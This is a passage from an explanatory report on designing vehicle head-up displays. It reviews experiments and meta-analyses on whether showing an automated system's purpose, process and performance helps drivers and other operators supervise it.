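A designer can simplify a display without removing any elements by showing each one only when it matters. The minimal HUDs showed a sign from 150 metres before it until 150 metres after it, which is about 11 seconds on each side at 50 km/h. A pedestrian crossing sign is useful as the car approaches, but it is clutter once the car has passed the crossing.

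A better rule is to show an element early enough to affect what the operator does and remove it once the operator can no longer act on it. The outline around the half-hidden pedestrian could appear when the pedestrian first limits the car's speed and disappear as the car passes her. During a takeover request, everything unrelated to the takeover should disappear. The mode symbol is an exception and should stay on the screen, because drivers easily overlook a state that is signalled only by something missing from the display. A display of the distance to a braking limit also has to stay if drivers are to learn from its gradual changes, which a warning cannot show.

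### Letting the driver or a computer choose

If people differ in what they need, the designer could let each person decide. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Participants could ask to see the program's reasoning for each mission. They did so on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it took no extra time and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for it and 12 always did.

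Letting participants choose whether to see the information did not make their decisions more accurate than always or never showing it. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised their workload. Participants asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, with an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 when they asked and 3.9 when they did not. They asked only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40 per cent of missions against 37, p = 0.10).

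This is a problem for a supervisor, who would have to realise that a scene is difficult before asking for help with it. The half-hidden pedestrian is dangerous because the street looks easy. Choosing what to display seems better suited to passengers, who can switch off a displayed path they find annoying without putting anyone at risk.

A program can make the choice instead, as in the three-day 2026 study, where one adjusted the display to raise people's ratings. Such a program might fade out a confidence gauge. It might also enlarge the display but remove the mode symbol, because drivers in the four-HUD experiment rated the automation level low and the fuller large display higher.

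The designer could instead have the program optimise for correct answers to probe questions, but one driver can't answer enough of them. If a driver answers about 60 per cent correctly, the program would need roughly 190 answers for each of two versions before a ten-point difference between them was twice its standard error. It would have to pool answers from many drivers, which would lose much of the personal fit that made the method attractive. The designer should also keep some elements fixed, such as the mode and any takeover request, so that the program can't fade them out.

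### Whether people need less with experience

Several people in the Coventry pod said they would no longer need to see the planned path once they trusted the vehicle. Riders in the Guangzhou taxis came to trust their vehicles whether or not they could see the path.

Jansen and colleagues measured reactions to the same kind of visualisation over three days. Average trust rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and perceived safety from 0.9 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3. Self-rated situation awareness (p = 0.90) and mental workload (p = 0.96) did not change detectably. Everyone saw the visualisations throughout, so the study can't show whether they still needed them by the third day.

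For people who have to judge the automation, practice may make information more valuable. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, constant access to the program's reasoning made no difference to accuracy in the first block of 50 missions. In the last block, people with access were better at telling good advice from bad (p = 0.03, d = 0.60), apparently because they had learned how to use the information. Each condition had a different group of about 29 people, so the comparison needs repeating.

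The wish for reassurance therefore seems to fall with experience, but these studies do not show that a supervisor's need for information also falls. None of the studies followed participants for months. Until one does, a carmaker could let regular passengers hide the path, but it should not automatically show a supervisor less information because she has driven many kilometres. She may have learned little about rare failures over that distance, and a software update can make what she learned out of date.

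### Cutting a display down

The procedure below starts with the decisions the operator has to make, because her preferences and the list of things the car can detect are both unreliable guides to what she needs.

1. **List the operator's decisions.** These depend on her role. A Level 2 supervisor decides whether to brake, accelerate, steer, stop a manoeuvre or watch something more closely. A passenger in a driverless taxi decides almost nothing, so a display for her has to justify itself by comfort.
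2. **Keep only what could change a decision.** For each element, the designer asks what the operator would do differently if it showed something else. If the answer is nothing, the element goes. The same question limits the detail. If a supervisor does the same thing at 90 and 95 per cent confidence, the display doesn't need to distinguish them.
3. **Set a place and a time for what remains.** Elements tied to an object go around it, and the others go low in the view. Each appears in time to affect the decision and leaves afterwards.
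4. **Test the display with each element missing in turn.** The tests should include needless slowdowns, which the supervisor ought to override, and hazards that the display does not mark, like the box on the track. Clutter is most likely to do its damage there.
5. **Remove what makes no difference, then test again.** Elements can depend on each other, so taking out two that each seem useless may do harm.

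For the supervisor on the street of vans, the second and third steps might give this result:

| Decision | Information that could change it | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to press the accelerator when the car slows | The car is slowing for a pedestrian | An outline around her, and the target speed |
| Whether to watch one gap more closely | The software is unsure about the person there | A broken outline, only while confidence is low |
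| Whether to start steering | Lane centring has dropped out | A mode symbol that changes conspicuously |
| Whether to stop a lane change | The car plans to move left | An arrow several seconds before the move |
| None | The parked vans, a sign for a car park, the outside temperature | Nothing |

The fourth step needs more people than designers may expect, because failing to find a difference does not show that an element is useless. The tester should decide beforehand how large a loss she would accept, then check that the results rule out a larger one. Suppose scores on ten probe questions have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, and each person sees one version. If removing the element does no harm, she needs about 63 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of one correct answer. Ruling out a loss of half an answer takes about 250. A small team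 can't test that many people for every element, so it should test the elements that cover the most road or that people look at most.

The designer should also give people enough practice before the test, since an element that seems useless in the first hour may only be unfamiliar. If drivers like an element that fails the test, she can move it to the dashboard, where it won't block their view of the road.

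## What displays that combine the three kinds of information have achieved

The trimmed display for the street of vans still shows all three kinds of information through the target speed, the outline around the pedestrian and the broken line that marks low confidence. The usual argument for combining the three is that each provides information the others don't. If so, the full display should work better than any version that lacks one kind. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a vehicle HUD.

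A few experiments have come close to testing what the combination achieves. Lindemann and colleagues' windscreen display in Munich contained all three kinds, and people answered more questions about the scene correctly with it than with a basic display, which was the only comparison. In 2022, Colley and colleagues tested displays of detection, prediction and the planned path, separately and together, but did not include a gauge of the car's confidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes a driving experiment with an interface that showed when the automated mode was available, what the car was doing, why, and what it had perceived. The review includes only one other driving experiment, and in both, people watched the car and never had to intervene. In one of the two, more transparency did not improve situation awareness.

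Researchers in other fields have tested combinations of purpose, performance and process information more directly. Their participants usually looked at a desktop screen, with more time than a driver has and no road to watch, so the results are only a guide to what a HUD might achieve.

### A robot that shows its state and its reasons

Boyce and colleagues ran one of the earliest of these tests for the US Army Research Laboratory in 2015. They asked 45 students to monitor a simulated robot vehicle that travelled with a squad of soldiers on foot. The robot appeared as an icon moving along a fixed route on a map. The students could not steer or stop it, and their only job was to follow what was happening and answer questions. The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each of three displays:

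- **Status only:** Icons showed the condition of the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red.
- **Status and reasons:** Coloured zones on the map also showed what could help or harm the robot. Red zones marked possible enemy shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green zones marked supporting fire, clear communications or easy ground.
- **Full display:** The opacity of each zone also showed whether the information about it was certain, and extra icons showed the expected condition of the robot's resources at the end of the route.

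Boyce and colleagues based these displays on the levels of the transparency model, which do not exactly match the three kinds of information. Everyone saw the route, which is purpose information, and the status icons gave basic performance information. The zones added process information by showing why a resource had fallen. The full display added more performance information and a forecast. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding reasons to a status display, and then of adding a forecast and uncertainty.

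After about 45 minutes of training, each student watched six scenarios. The researchers asked eight questions three times in each scenario and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Question | Status only | Status and reasons | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource should the robot worry about least? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
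| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How often have you stopped to answer questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last pass through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The last row is weaker evidence for process information than it appears, because the status-only group's display did not show the zones, so these students had no way of knowing why the resources fell. Boyce and colleagues note that the correct answer for them would have been "I don't know", so the 31 per cent may mostly reflect how often they admitted this. The researchers decided that the last three questions were unfair to the status-only group and left them out of the comparison between all three displays. They also left out the question about stops because the scores varied by different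 amounts in the three groups.

On the four remaining questions, the average score was 78 per cent with status only, 78 per cent with status and reasons, and 76 per cent with the full display. The overall test was still significant (p = 0.014). It compares the pattern of scores across the four questions, so it can be significant even when the averages are almost equal. For example, the status-only group was best at naming the green resources, while the status-and-reasons group was best at recalling which resource had fallen last. No follow-up comparison between displays on a single question was significant.

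Boyce and colleagues interpret the overall test as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level of transparency. The averages do not support this interpretation, because the full display had the lowest. The researchers are more cautious in the report's abstract, where they write that the questions revealed no significant differences between the displays.

Students who saw the zones could usually explain why a resource had fallen, so people can pick up reasons from a display and remember them. But there is no sign that knowing the reasons helped them keep track of the robot's condition. With 15 students per group, a simple comparison of two displays has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is large. Boyce and colleagues describe the work as better suited to being a pilot study.

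### The parts of the full display that nobody mentioned

Boyce and colleagues also compared the full display with the display of status and reasons, using six of the questions, and found no difference (p = 0.978). This result provides little evidence about the value of showing forecasts or uncertainty, because none of the eight questions tested whether students knew what condition the robot would be in later or how certain a hazard was.

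More worryingly for anyone planning a full display, adding the forecast icons and the uncertainty seems to have made the students rely mostly on the simplest element, the status icons. At the end, the researchers asked the students which parts of the interface they had used or found useful, and they could name more than one. In the group with status and reasons, 11 of the 15 named the zones and five named the status icons. With the full display, 12 named the status icons, only three named the zones, and nobody named the forecast icons or the uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues mention that other work in their laboratory found the same pattern in a route-planning task.

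The students with the full display still explained 79 per cent of the falls correctly, so they must have been looking at the zones to some extent. Their answers may describe what they felt they relied on more than what they saw. Even so, any test of a full windscreen display should check whether supervisors stop using the outline around a pedestrian once a confidence gauge and a planned path appear. If they do, the additions may have drawbacks beyond the space they take up.

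Trust showed a similar pattern. On a questionnaire scored from 11 to 77, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 with the display of status and reasons, but fell slightly with the other two displays. These changes differed by a barely significant amount across the three displays (p = 0.045), and no two displays differed significantly from each other. On a second trust questionnaire, given before and after the task, the changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.68). The robot performed the same way for everyone, so the rise does not show that trust became better calibrated. Workload was similar with all three displays, at 37 to 41 out of 100.

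### When people have to decide something

Later experiments with the same robot gave people a video feed and also asked them to look out for threats around the robot. Van de Merwe and colleagues report mixed results. In one experiment, people understood and anticipated the robot's situation better when the display added hazards, constraints and uncertainty. In another, in-depth information about the factors behind the robot's messages did not improve awareness. Eye tracking also showed that when the display contained more information, people's gaze rested on it for longer at a time. There was little evidence that the extra information changed how accurately they detected threats. Longer looks at a display matter more on a street than at a desk, because they leave less time to watch the road.

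Transparency has done better when people had to judge a proposal. In two similar experiments from the review, software proposed plans for defending a military base with uncrewed vehicles, and participants had to choose the best plan. As the software revealed more, participants in one experiment accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Participants in the other also made a higher share of correct choices. The gain in rejections matters because Tatasciore and colleagues found that fuller information only made people accept good advice more often. However, in at least one experiment with several uncrewed vehicles, participants responded more slowly when the software revealed more.

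The task may explain the difference. Someone choosing between plans can use every reason the software gives, while someone only watching a robot has no decision that the extra information could improve. A supervisor on the street of vans mostly watches, but she can also accept or reject each proposed slowdown.

Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators suggest that the content and position of information both matter. When the system reported only which equipment had failed, operators' self-rated awareness did not improve. In a second experiment, it also reported why, and their ratings rose. Displays that showed the automation's activity next to the relevant components helped operators respond faster to disturbances. In a third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. These screens brought no clear benefit,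 and operators detected fewer plant deviations.

This fits the idea that information helps most when it appears beside what it describes, for example as an outline around a pedestrian rather than in a list of detected objects in a corner of the windscreen. But the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the position of the information may not explain the result. The higher ratings in the second experiment could reflect greater confidence rather than greater awareness.

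More information can also repeat what people already know. In another experiment from the review, participants controlled a robot that announced what it perceived and what it would do, in messages like "I see an obstacle on the left, so I will turn right". Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision, which almost anyone would have guessed, made no difference to their awareness. Before adding a third kind of information to a display, a designer should check whether people can already work it out from the other two.

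### Reliability and reasons in a city game

*The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006), a dissertation from North Carolina State University, discusses purpose, process and performance as bases of trust. Its experiment varied only performance (how well an automated adviser performed) and process (whether people could see how it worked).

Participants managed a simulated city and tried to keep its population healthy by adding hospitals, housing, businesses and other services. An automated adviser made suggestions, which were highly reliable for some participants but not for others. Some participants saw the adviser's algorithm as text, some saw it as a diagram, and some didn't see it.

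Oduor found that trust depended directly on how reliable people thought the adviser was. Showing the algorithm, either as text or as a diagram, also affected trust. Both factors affected how well people managed the city. Trust therefore seems to have depended on process as well as performance, as Lee and See's theory would predict.

The experiment is less helpful for deciding what to display. Participants had to learn how reliable the adviser was by using it, whereas a confidence gauge would show this directly. They were also playing a city game, so they could study the algorithm between decisions. Text and diagrams affected trust similarly, but that is weak evidence for putting a sentence on a windscreen, where reading time matters far more.

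### Why the pooled evidence disagrees

Individual experiments disagree. The most favourable average comes from a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises. Transparency improved the accuracy of people working with automation by a large amount and their speed by a medium amount. By convention, a large effect is about 0.8 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. Situation awareness also improved, and people depended on the automation more. Greater dependence raises accuracy wherever the automation is usually right, so people may have become more accurate without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

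Results were much less favourable in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, in which Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi concluded that there is little evidence that transparency works as a general principle. Different ways of implementing it had led to contradictory results, even in similar settings.

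The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because an average of ten studies with widely varying results can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effects in ten experiments average 0.4 standard deviations in favour of transparency, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between experiments. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the true average could be large or zero. The analyses may also have covered different experiments and outcomes. Sargent and colleagues counted different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm.

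For a designer, the variation is more important than the average. In the invented example, several of the ten displays would probably have made performance worse, and she could not tell from the average whether hers was one of them. In some of the studies covered by Bhaskara's report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, more transparency helped, but the highest level did not always give the best result.

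Both kinds of average are weak evidence about driving. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 53 per cent of the experiments were military and only 12 per cent concerned cars. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

In all 17 experiments in the review, each fuller display contained everything in the simpler one, so even a larger sample could not have shown whether uncertainty would be just as useful without the reasons. Designers need to know this because space on a windscreen is limited.

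### Adding a confidence figure to advice people already understand

Pharmer and colleagues ran their own test of transparency, using a simulated ship about to collide with another. An automated adviser recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and students had eight seconds to decide. The students knew that the adviser was sometimes wrong, but not how often.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the adviser considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. When the adviser correctly recommended a left turn, students followed the advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier experiment with an adviser that ignored the rules. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier experiment.

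Pharmer and colleagues attribute this improvement to the explanation. They may be right, but the adviser's algorithm also changed, and the comparison is between separate experiments. The result is still encouraging for process information, which doesn't have to be on the display. A short lesson before the first drive could teach a supervisor some of what they need to know about how the car makes decisions.

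The second experiment added performance information. All 56 students learned which factors the adviser considered, and half also saw its confidence beside each recommendation. The adviser was less confident and made more mistakes on harder problems.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Advice correct | Students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
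| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The last column combines students who saw the confidence figure and students who did not. Overall, those who saw it followed 75 per cent of the recommendations to turn, and those who didn't followed 72 per cent (p = 0.5). The test statistic corresponds to an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, although the paper prints 0.49. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the figure followed it more often (61 per cent against 51), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Students who saw the figure also did not steer significantly further from the other ship.

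A Bayesian test found about three times as much support for no difference as for a difference, which is only modest evidence. With about 28 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.75 standard deviations or more.

Inaccurate confidence figures may also have contributed to this result. The advice was correct between 59 and 100 per cent of the time, but the figures ranged only from 65 to 80. A student who saw 78 per cent beside an easy problem had some reason to doubt advice that was never wrong. The calibration check described earlier would have revealed this mismatch. The experiment therefore shows that compressed and partly misleading confidence figures did not help, but it does not show whether accurate ones would.

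Students who distrusted the adviser also had little chance of doing better alone, because the difficult problems were those in which turning left and turning right were almost equally safe. On the street of vans, by contrast, a supervisor who learns that the software is unsure can look at the gap between the vans and judge it herself. Performance information is probably worth adding only where the operator can check the software's judgment independently.

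Trust again predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, students' trust in the adviser correlated only moderately (0.45) with how often they followed its advice, and explained about a fifth of the variation in compliance.

### Whether better information changes what drivers do

Better understanding matters to a carmaker mainly if it changes how drivers act. Takeovers are a natural place to look for such a change, because the right action is usually clear and the driver has to choose it quickly.

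Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, tested this with 21 people in a virtual-reality simulator at Virginia Tech. The simulated car drove itself at 55 mph in the middle lane while the participant counted letters on a screen in the centre console. After 30 to 90 seconds, the car signalled the participant to take over. On most drives, an obstacle was about five seconds ahead. One car always followed and another was in a blind spot, so the driver had to choose the free lane.

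Each participant experienced three visual displays, combined with different sounds:

- a letter in the instrument panel that turned red when the automation switched off;
- a fixed HUD with a small plan of the car and the lanes around it, showing which were free;
- an augmented-reality HUD that coloured the lanes themselves, green if they were free and red if they were not.

| Measure | Instrument panel | Fixed HUD | Coloured lanes |
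|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.03 s | 1.74 s | 1.60 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.06 s | 2.33 s | 2.51 s |
| Situation awareness score | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| Median preference (0–10) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Drivers responded significantly sooner with either HUD than with the instrument panel. With the coloured lanes, they responded 0.42 seconds sooner, the time a car at 55 mph takes to travel about 10 metres. They were also 0.45 seconds further from a collision at the closest point, so nearly all of that extra margin may come from the earlier response. The two HUDs did not differ significantly.

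Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.133), and neither did the share of correct responses. Across all the displays, drivers responded correctly on 84 per cent of the drives. The estimates for correct responses were too imprecise to rule out either no benefit or a very large one.

So drivers acted sooner without measurably understanding more. Greatbatch and colleagues suggest that awareness scores were high throughout because the other cars always started in the same places, and participants could learn the pattern over 30 drives. The score also gave credit for recognising which alerts the car had used, which has little to do with awareness of the road. The researchers asked their questions after the driver had responded. By then, drivers who had started with no idea of the traffic might have looked around, so a real difference at the moment of takeover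 could have disappeared.

The experiment also can't show what made the HUDs faster. Both put the request in the driver's forward view and showed which lanes were free, while the instrument panel did neither. A HUD with only the red letter might have saved as much time. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could help settle this, but did not have the budget to analyse them fully.

### Following a green lane without knowing why

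The Virginia Tech result can also be interpreted differently. A green lane shows what the software has detected, but it also works as an instruction, so a driver can steer into it without knowing where the other cars are. In this invented example, 100 drivers take over with each display and then answer a question about the positions of the surrounding cars.

| | Instrument panel | Coloured lanes |
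|---|---|---|
| Knew where the cars were | 60 | 62 |
| … and chose the free lane | 57 | 59 |
| Did not know | 40 | 38 |
| … and chose the free lane | 20 | 32 |
| Total who chose the free lane | 77 | 91 |

The coloured lanes raise the number of correct choices by 14, but 12 of these come from drivers who did not know where the other cars were. These drivers guessed when they used the instrument panel, and they follow the colour when the lanes are coloured. Following the colour makes them safer as long as it is right. If the software misses a motorcycle in the blind spot and colours that lane green, nothing warns them.

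A tester can find out how many drivers treat the display as an instruction by including a few takeovers in which the simulator colours an occupied lane green. Drivers who use the display to understand the traffic should hesitate or check the mirror, while those who treat it as an instruction will steer straight into the other car. These trials should come last, because a driver who has seen one false green lane will probably treat the next one differently.
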